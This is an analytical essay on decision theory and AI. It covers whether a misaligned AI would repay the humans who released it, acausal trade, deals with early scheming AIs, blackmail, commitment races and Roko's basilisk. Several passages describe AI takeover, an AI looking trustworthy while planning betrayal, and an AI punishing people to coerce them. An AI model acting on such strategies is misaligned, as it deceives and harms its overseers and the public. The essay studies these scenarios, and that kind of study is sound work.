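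Soares argued in 2022 that following functional decision theory wouldn't by itself lead an AI to repay the people who released it. Agents that follow the theory cooperate only when doing so furthers their goals. In Newcomb's problem, they take one box if the predictor fills it only for one-boxers, but they take both if it was filled regardless of what they would choose. Likewise, a paperclip-maximizing AI would repay people only if that got it more paperclips, which requires their decision to release it to have depended on whether it would repay them.

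A little algebra makes the point clearer. Suppose people would release the AI with probability *r* if it was going to repay them and *t* if it was going to betray them, and that repaying means giving up a share *c* of the universe. By repaying, it can expect *r* × (1 − *c*) of the universe, and by betraying them, it can expect *t*. It therefore repays only if

*c* < 1 − *t*/*r*.

To get half the universe, people would have to be more than twice as likely to release an AI that would hand it over as one that wouldn't. If they can't tell the two apart, the probabilities of release, *t* and *r*, are equal and they get nothing. Soares imagines people who think an AI has a 50% chance of handing over half the universe and release it because an expected quarter beats their alternatives. They would also have released an AI that looked the same but would keep everything, so the AI has no reason to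 share. A general preference for releasing friendly AIs over unfriendly ones doesn't change this, because the AI's incentive depends on whether people could tell what that particular AI would do.

Soares adds that an AI would have a strong incentive to look trustworthy while planning a betrayal. People would need to understand its mind well enough to rule this out, and to check that it understood what they wanted in return. Anyone who could do this could probably build an AI that helped them without a bargain. A rival AI might also offer the first one better terms than humans would, in exchange for a chance to exist.

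The main argument seems correct about what functional decision theory recommends. An AI that followed evidential or causal decision theory would be even less likely to repay anyone, because by the time it could do so, it would already know it was free.

Several critics accept this for large shares but not for tiny ones. One thinks a misaligned AI is fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on satisfying living people's preferences. By the formula above, it would give up a trillionth of the universe if repaying raised its chance of release by even slightly more than a trillionth of that chance. Soares answers that even a star system, only about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, is still worth a lot of paperclips. A superintelligence could study what people had examined before they released it and become more than certain enough that their choice hadn't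 depended on its intentions. That would take evidence as strong as correctly predicting about 80 coin tosses, which may not be much for such an AI.

Other critics suggest a different trading partner. Perhaps humans, or creatures like them, build a friendly AI in another part of the universe or another branch of quantum history. They could make some paperclips there in exchange for a paperclip-making AI sparing people here. Their superintelligent successors, unlike the people who released the AI here, might be able to predict what it would do.

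Suppose humans succeed in one of every hundred similar worlds and AIs with other goals take over the other 99. If each AI has to give up a billionth of its world's resources to spare people, the surviving humans would have to offer a little more than 99 billionths of theirs, or about one part in ten million. This total stays the same however many goals the AIs have, although Soares objects that the survivors would have to divide their offer among many possible goals besides making paperclips. If there are a thousand equally common goals, AIs with each goal get a thousandth of the offer, but they also control only a thousandth of the 99 worlds. His other doubts, which are harder to answer, are that the survivors would need to know which goals such AIs had, that arranging the trade might take more resources than it gained, and that the survivors might prefer to spend the resources on their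 own world.

The survivors would also face the hitchhiker's problem. By the time they could carry out their side of the trade, they would already be safe, and they might no longer think that sparing people in other worlds was worth what they had to give up. For this reason, one supporter of the trade wants people to commit to it now, before they know which kind of world they live in. An updateless survivor would carry out the trade even without an earlier commitment.

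*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a reply to Soares, traces such ideas to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later discussed one version as "anthropic capture". In the simulation version, the survivors run many simulations of young AIs and reward those that spare their simulated humans. An AI that can't tell whether it is in a simulation then has a reason to spare people, even if it reasons causally. Similarly, a causal agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box if she might be the predictor's simulation of her.

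Let *m* be the probability the AI gives to being in such a simulation, *R* the reward, and *c* what it would lose by sparing people if it is in the real world. It spares them if *m* × *R* is greater than (1 − *m*) × *c*. Soares expects the AI to recognise the real world, partly because no simulation could give it as much computing power. He also asks why it should expect simulators to reward kindness to humans rather than, say, building giant gold obelisks. The answer depends on how many civilisations would want to save creatures like us, which nobody knows.

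Even a successful trade might not prevent a disaster. The critic who expects AIs to spend a tiny fraction of their resources on people also thinks an AI might kill hundreds of millions of people while taking over. Sparing people probably requires the AI to give up the most at that stage, when it still has rivals and may not yet be able to predict distant trading partners. An AI might also scan people's brains and revive them later, which would take fewer resources than leaving them alive.

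Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers a more modest alternative to acausal trade, which is to make ordinary deals with early misaligned AIs. These AIs have less than about a 1% chance of taking over, so their alternatives to a deal are poor. Such an AI might reveal its aims or do useful safety work in return for something it wants later. People can tell it about the deal, so neither side has to rely on similarity or on predicting a distant stranger. The deal works only if the AI has goals that people can satisfy with fairly few resources and trusts that they aren't deceiving it. The humans would already have the benefit when their turn came to fulfil their side of the deal. But unlike the last survivor of a one-shot game, they would have ordinary causal reasons to keep their word, since later AIs could learn how they had treated earlier ones.

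## Threats, blackmail and commitments not to give in

Someone who can predict your choices has a reason to help you if you will repay the favour, and a reason to threaten you if you will give in. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem and a blackmailer both act because they expect you to pay, so a theory that recommends cooperating with predictors also has to deal with predictors who want to exploit you.

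### A blackmailer who chooses his victims

Suppose a blackmailer has found out something embarrassing about you. You would lose 4 by paying him and 10 if he exposed you. He can predict with 95% accuracy whether you would pay, and he threatens you only if he expects you to pay. Otherwise he leaves you alone and you lose nothing.

If you are disposed to pay, he threatens you with 95% probability, so your expected loss is 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. If you are disposed to refuse, he threatens you only when he misjudges you, which has a 5% chance of happening, so your expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

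Once the threat arrives, a causal agent pays, because losing 4 is better than losing 10. An evidential agent also pays, because she already knows about the threat and refusing would no longer be evidence that she had escaped one. Before the prediction, both agents would have given up to 3.3 to bind themselves to refuse. A functional agent refuses without binding herself, because her calculation still includes the cases in which no threat arrives. In the one case in twenty where the blackmailer misjudges her, she loses 10 instead of the 4 she would have lost by paying.

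Her answer depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts. If he is right with probability *a*, a payer expects to lose 4*a* and a refuser expects to lose 10 × (1 − *a*). Refusing is therefore better only when *a* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If his accuracy is below that threshold, a functional agent pays too.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with larger stakes. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and you $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless you send her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She therefore starts it only if she is confident that you will pay. Suppose she always threatens payers but also threatens 0.09% of refusers by mistake. A policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an agent who follows functional decision theory refuses.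 If the error rate rises to 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100, and the agent pays.

### A blackmailer who threatens everyone

Now suppose the first blackmailer threatens you whatever he expects you to do. A payer loses 4 and a refuser loses 10, so an agent who follows functional decision theory pays. The theory therefore recommends refusing only when refusers receive sufficiently fewer threats than payers. If the blackmailer threatens everyone he expects to pay and more than about 35% of those he expects to refuse, paying is the better policy.

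Adopting the rule "threaten everyone" does not give blackmailers an easy way to defeat functional agents. Threatening people who refuse brings in no money, and carrying out the threats may leave the blackmailer worse off. If he adopts the rule only because he foresees that functional agents will pay anyone who follows it, he is still responding to a prediction about them, and he would have had no reason to adopt it if they were going to refuse. A functional agent should therefore pay a blackmailer who threatens everyone out of spite, but refuse one who does so because he expects it to work on her.

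She may not know which kind of blackmailer she faces. Let *w* be the probability that he would threaten her regardless of her policy, and suppose that otherwise he would foresee a refusal and leave her alone. She loses 4 if her policy is to pay and an average of 10*w* if it is to refuse, so she should refuse only if *w* is below 40%.

The LessWrong reference page *Roko's basilisk* suggests that the best general response to blackmail is to commit credibly to never giving in. This is good advice against blackmailers who choose their victims, which is probably the usual case, but it goes further than functional decision theory.

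### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz thinks it is absurd to refuse a blackmailer once the threat has arrived. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again, so refusing won't discourage anyone else. Functional decision theory advises you to refuse, which Schwarz calls "insane". Blackmailers may usually avoid people who would refuse, but this one has already threatened you, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

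Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such conclusions look odd, but reply that an agent whose decision function led her to pay when threatened would receive more threats. For the same reason, an agent who refuses to pay wouldn't want to switch to causal decision theory even after receiving the blackmailer's letter. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. They again disagree about whether to evaluate an agent's success from before or after the prediction.

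Schwarz objects to the theory's advice to refuse, but the theory gives that advice less often than his example suggests. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than about one refuser in a million. If he threatens one in a thousand, refusing costs $1,000 on average, and a functional agent pays the dollar. Schwarz stipulates an extremely reliable blackmailer, but the blackmailer would have to be far more reliable than the predictors in most of these puzzles.

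Schwarz also objects to how a functional agent reaches her decision. When she considers refusing, nearly all the possibilities she imagines are ones in which no threat arrives, so she evaluates the act by looking at cases where she doesn't perform it. This is another obstacle to borrowing Joyce's theorem about expected utility, which assumes that when you suppose an act, the act takes place. A defender can answer that she is choosing a policy, and that a good policy on blackmail is one she rarely has to carry out.

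A causal agent can resist blackmail if she is proud enough. If giving in would feel as bad to her as losing more than 6, then paying 4 would be worse for her than the loss of 10 from exposure, so she refuses. A blackmailer who can see this leaves her alone. But her pride also makes her refuse the blackmailer who threatens everyone, and she is then exposed, which a functional agent would have avoided by paying.

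### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a scheme that works on evidential agents but not on causal or functional ones. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor known for her honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts, without error, whether you would send her $1,000 if you received a certain letter. She sends you the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

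- The house has no termites, and you will pay when you receive the letter.
- The house has termites, and you won't pay when you receive the letter.

The letter explains this rule. The puzzle is called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exactly one of these".

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| You are disposed to pay | The letter arrives and you lose $1,000 | No letter, and you lose $1,000,000 |
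| You are disposed to refuse | No letter, and you lose nothing | The letter arrives and you lose $1,000,000 |

Suppose the chance of termites was 1% before any letter came. Someone disposed to pay can expect to lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $10,990. Someone disposed to refuse can expect to lose $10,000. A person's disposition affects whether the letter arrives, but not whether there are termites.

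An evidential agent who receives the letter reasons that if she pays, her house has no termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays, and the predictor can make money from her by sending her selected good news. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she pays even if she understands her own desires perfectly and already expects to pay. Before the letter came, she would have paid up to $990 to bind herself to refuse.

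Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. Suppose each has received the letter, has termites, and wonders what would have happened if she had paid. The causal agent thinks she would still have had the letter and the termites, but $1,000 less. This requires her to imagine that an infallible predictor has made a mistake. The functional agent thinks she would still have had the termites but would never have received the letter.

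An *updateless* evidentialist refuses too. She chooses a policy before taking the letter into account, so she compares the probability of termites given that she is someone who pays with the probability given that she is someone who refuses. If her disposition is not evidence about her house, both probabilities are 1%, and paying only adds to her losses. Paying is correlated with having no termites only among people who receive the letter, because of how the predictor selects them. She also refuses the blackmailer who chooses his victims, since being a refuser is evidence that he will leave her alone.

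XOR blackmail is therefore a strong objection to combining evidential reasoning with updating on the letter, but not to evidential reasoning in general. An updateless evidentialist can still disagree with a functional agent if dispositions are evidence about termites, as they would be if stubborn people tended to buy old wooden houses. If being a payer lowers the probability of termites by more than about a tenth of a percentage point, the evidentialist pays, while the functional agent still refuses.

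### Threats and offers

XOR blackmail involves no threat, despite its name, because the predictor has no power over the termites and doesn't harm you if you refuse. A common way to define a threat is to compare what happens if you refuse with a baseline, which is what the other person would have done if they had no hope of influencing you. You have received a threat if refusing leaves you worse off than the baseline, and an offer if refusing leaves you no worse off and accepting would leave you better off.

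By this test, the blackmailer makes a threat, because he would otherwise have kept quiet. The hitchhiker's driver makes an offer, because she would otherwise have driven on, even though you will die if you refuse. A functional agent treats the two differently without needing a definition of a threat. She only needs to know how each would respond to her policy:

| | If they expect you to pay | If they expect you to refuse | Better policy |
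|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | She rescues you | She drives on | Pay |
| Blackmailer who chooses his victims | He threatens you | He leaves you alone | Refuse |
| Blackmailer who threatens everyone | He threatens you | He threatens you | Pay |

The last row shows that an act can meet the definition of a threat even when refusing isn't the best policy. The third blackmailer is certainly making a threat, but refusing him doesn't help.

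The baseline can also be hard to identify. Suppose the driver would have rescued you for nothing if she had thought you would never pay. Her demand for $1,000 is then a threat to withhold help you would otherwise have received, and a functional agent refuses to pay. Or suppose that you and a stranger can share $10 if you agree on how to divide it, and he says he will accept nothing less than $8. He is offering you $2 if the baseline is no agreement, but threatening to take $5 from you if the baseline is an even split. You need a view about what division is fair to decide which description is right.

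The clearest threats are those to do something *because* the victim would hate it. In a comment quoted in *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky calls agents who make such threats "utility function inverters", because they aim for the opposite of what the victim values. He thinks sane agents should oppose them without using the same tactic. He has also proposed that agents should, as a general rule, accept every mutually beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. Nobody has turned this into a formal theory, which would need a definition of blackmail that works in the difficult cases.

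### Commitment races

A policy of refusing threats works if blackmailers learn about it before they decide whom to threaten, but a policy of carrying out threats also works if victims learn about it before they decide how to respond. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this gives agents a dangerous incentive to commit as early as possible.

The argument is about "consequentialists" in a narrow sense: agents who consider only the expected consequences of their options and don't care whether those options result from someone else's bad behaviour. They give in to credible threats, and they make threats when they expect others to give in. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window forces a consequentialist to swerve, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

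Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide. Each can commit to taking 8 or wait to see what the other does. Your payoff comes first in each cell.

| | The other waits | The other commits |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| You commit | 8, 2 | −10, −10 |

Let *c* be your probability that the other agent commits. Committing is worth 8 − 18*c* and waiting is worth 5 − 3*c*, so you should commit if *c* is below 20%. If each agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will commit, each expects to get 6.2 by committing and 4.7 by waiting, so they both commit and each lose 10.

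Kokotajlo emphasizes that who commits "first" depends on who learns about whose commitment before deciding, not necessarily on who commits earlier in time. If you commit without working out what the other agent will do, and she then works out what you have done, she has to adapt to you. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before thinking very much about each other, especially if others may be predicting their thoughts.

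Agents that commit hastily can make foolish commitments. In an example from Kokotajlo, two AI systems each try to prevent exploitation by committing to punish bullies severely. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they later meet, each considers the other a bully, and they go to war.

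Yudkowsky doubts that rational agents would get caught in such races. Suppose you think $5 each is a fair division of $10, and somebody insists on $6. You can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. He then expects slightly less than $5, so he gains nothing from the demand, no matter when he committed to it. If he insists on $8, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/8. This policy means you sometimes turn down $2 and get nothing, but it removes the incentive to make greedy demands. It also limits the damage from honest disagreements about fairness. If he sincerely thinks $6 is his fair share, you fail to agree only about one time in six.

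However, the policy deters only people whose demands depend on how they expect you to respond. If someone committed to demanding $8 without considering your policy, turning him down costs you $2 without discouraging anyone. Yudkowsky has since agreed that this is a structural problem that he doesn't know how to solve.

A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposes penalties that grow gradually. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Suppose that two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other receives above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with *x*% of the pie, then

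*x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 47. The overlapping demands destroy 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

The post's author later found a possible flaw. An agent who uses such penalties might do better by making an exception for anyone who committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. The exception wouldn't have encouraged those people, and giving in to them would avoid a damaging fight. But people would then benefit from committing blindly to extreme demands.

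### Why better decision theory doesn't prevent conflict

Sufficiently rational agents can still fight, even though afterwards both sides can usually think of an agreement that would have left them better off. The two agents who each saw a 10% chance of a clash both thought the risk worth taking, and both followed the better policy given what they believed.

Private information makes such risks more likely. If one side has a 70% chance of winning a fight, both might prefer to split the prize 70 to 30 instead of fighting. But the stronger side has an incentive to claim that its chance is 90%, and the other may have no way to check.

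Bargaining is harder than the prisoner's dilemma because many agreements would be better for both sides than fighting, and each side prefers a different one. A player who knows it should cooperate still has to decide what share to demand. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that if each player aims for an equilibrium slightly better for itself, the result may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

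Functional decision theory prevents a clash between exact twins. In the table above, if one commits, both commit and lose 10, and if one waits, both wait and get 5, so they wait. But two agents can accept the same decision theory and still reason differently about a particular negotiation. They may start from different probabilities, describe the problem differently or pay attention to different evidence.

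A partial link may still be enough if fighting would do both agents great harm. Suppose the other agent makes the same decision as you with probability *q*, and otherwise has a 10% chance of committing. With the payoffs in the table, waiting is better if *q* is above about 9%. If a fight left each agent with 1 instead of −10, *q* would have to be above about 39%. The link between similar agents is therefore most useful for preventing the worst fights, and agents who expect to lose little from a fight could still have one.

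Updateless decision theory prevents one kind of foolish commitment. An updateless agent can respond to new arguments and evidence as she would have wanted to from the start, so she isn't stuck with a demand just because she failed to think of something earlier. But she has a reason not to adapt to the other agent's demand, because always adapting would encourage greedy demands. If both agents ignore each other's demands, they are playing chicken again, and each will demand a large share if she thinks the other will probably back down.

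A promise to make only fair demands works if nearly everyone makes the same promise, or if the other side adjusts its demands to yours. You can't count on the other side adjusting, since you have just decided not to adjust to them. Causal agents have the same difficulty whenever they can make their commitments visible, so commitment races can also arise among agents who don't accept acausal reasoning.

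### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Agents who can't always avoid conflict may still be able to make it less harmful. One proposal is to adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless aim that you add to your own so that people will threaten it instead of what you originally cared about. Suppose you come to treat having a cheap vase broken as a loss of 10, as bad as having your secret exposed. If the vase is slightly easier to attack, a blackmailer will threaten to break it. When he misjudges you and carries out his threat, your secret stays safe because he only breaks the vase.

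If you refuse to pay, your expected loss by your original values falls from 0.5 to almost nothing. If you pay, you gain nothing from the method, because you still pay 4 whenever the blackmailer threatens you. The method therefore reduces the harm when a blackmailer carries out a threat, but not when you give in to one.

A surrogate goal, such as caring about the vase, works only if you respond to threats against the vase exactly as you would to threats to reveal your secret. If you gave in more readily, you would attract more blackmailers, and if less readily, they would go back to threatening to reveal the secret. Most people can't decide to care about a vase, and a blackmailer wouldn't believe them if they said they did. It might be easier to give an AI system a surrogate goal, if others could check that it had one.

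Oesterheld and Conitzer have developed a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement. This is a change in how agents play a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before, even if nobody can predict how the original game would have gone. For example, the agents in the table could agree to fight less destructively, so that each loses 2 instead of 10 in a clash. If they otherwise behave as they would have, neither can end up worse off.

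But agents may behave differently once they take the smaller loss into account. When each agent loses 2 in a clash instead of 10, committing is better than waiting if *c*, the chance that the other agent commits, is below about 43%, compared with 20% before. Two agents who each think the other has a 30% chance of committing would originally have waited and got 5 each. After the agreement, they would both commit and lose 2 each. For the improvement to be safe, they have to bargain *as if* they would still lose 10 in a clash.

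This makes it harder to get everyone to take part. An agent who is confident that the other will back down may refuse to join an agreement that makes conflict less destructive, because he fears it would make her bolder. She can promise to demand no more than she would have without the agreement, but he then has to verify what she would have demanded, which is harder than checking an ordinary promise.

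### Roko's basilisk

An acausal threat works through the victim's prediction of the threatener, without any message or contact. The best-known example comes from a July 2010 post on LessWrong by a user called Roko. It concerned an AI that acts on "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Roko's argument goes roughly as follows:

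1. Such an AI would do so much good that it would want people to bring it into existence as soon as possible.
2. People alive today can help by giving money to reduce the risks to humanity's survival.
3. Some of them can predict how the AI would behave, so its future policy can affect what they do now.
4. They would give more if they expected the AI to punish people who knew about these risks and didn't give all they could.
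5. The AI would therefore have a policy of punishing them, and would carry it out even though their decisions were already in the past.

Roko thought that people who had considered the argument were in the most danger, because they could better predict the AI. Readers later named the argument after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills with a glance. Roko meant it as a reason not to build an AI of this kind, though many accounts present it as a reason to help build one.

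According to *Roko's basilisk*, most LessWrong users who commented rejected the argument. Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. The ban made the idea famous and led outsiders to assume that people on the site believed it. In 2014 a Slate article called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Yudkowsky wrote that year that he had never thought Roko's version was correct, but that he had worried some variant might work and saw no benefit in spreading such ideas.

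The argument has a weakness that doesn't depend on decision theory. An AI that acted on humanity's considered values would presumably not torture people for failing to donate. To test the rest of the argument, suppose that the AI has no such scruples. The theories then disagree about both what it would do and how a person who took the threat seriously should respond:

| Theory | Would the AI carry out the punishment? | Would a person who was sure of the threat give in? |
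|---|---|---|
| Causal | No, because it can't change past donations | Yes, if giving costs less than the punishment |
| Evidential | No, because it already knows who gave | Yes, for the same reason |
| Functional or updateless | Only if the policy had made people more likely to give | No, if the AI would foresee a refusal and not make the threat |

Step 5 fails if the AI follows causal or evidential decision theory, because once the AI exists, punishing people uses up resources and gains it nothing. Any punishment would come after the person's decision, so if she were certain that the AI would punish her for not giving, she would have a reason to give even if she reasoned causally. But if she knows that the AI reasons causally, she has no reason to expect the punishment.

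A functional or updateless AI could carry out the threat in principle, for the same reason that it would pay the hitchhiker's driver. For this to be worthwhile, people's behaviour must depend on what the AI would *actually* do. Let *d* be how much likelier a person is to help if the AI really would punish her for refusing than if it wouldn't. The policy benefits the AI only if

*d* × (value of her help) > expected cost of punishing.

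As in Soares's argument about whether an AI would repay humanity, *d* is zero if people can't tell the two kinds of AI apart.

Steps 3 and 4 therefore fail, because nobody can predict a future superintelligence in enough detail. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that no human had enough knowledge to become a victim of such blackmail, even by trying. He added that the AI would most like people to *believe* that it would punish them, without having to do it. A person would need very strong evidence to rule out that the AI would skip the punishment, and she has no reason to look for that evidence, since finding it would only make her easier to blackmail.

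Even with perfect knowledge, a functional agent could defeat the threat by refusing, as long as the AI threatened her only because it expected her to give in. She would have to give in only if its policy didn't depend on hers and the punishment was worse than helping. But an AI that punished people whatever they were going to do wouldn't be following Roko's argument, in which it punishes people to change their behaviour.
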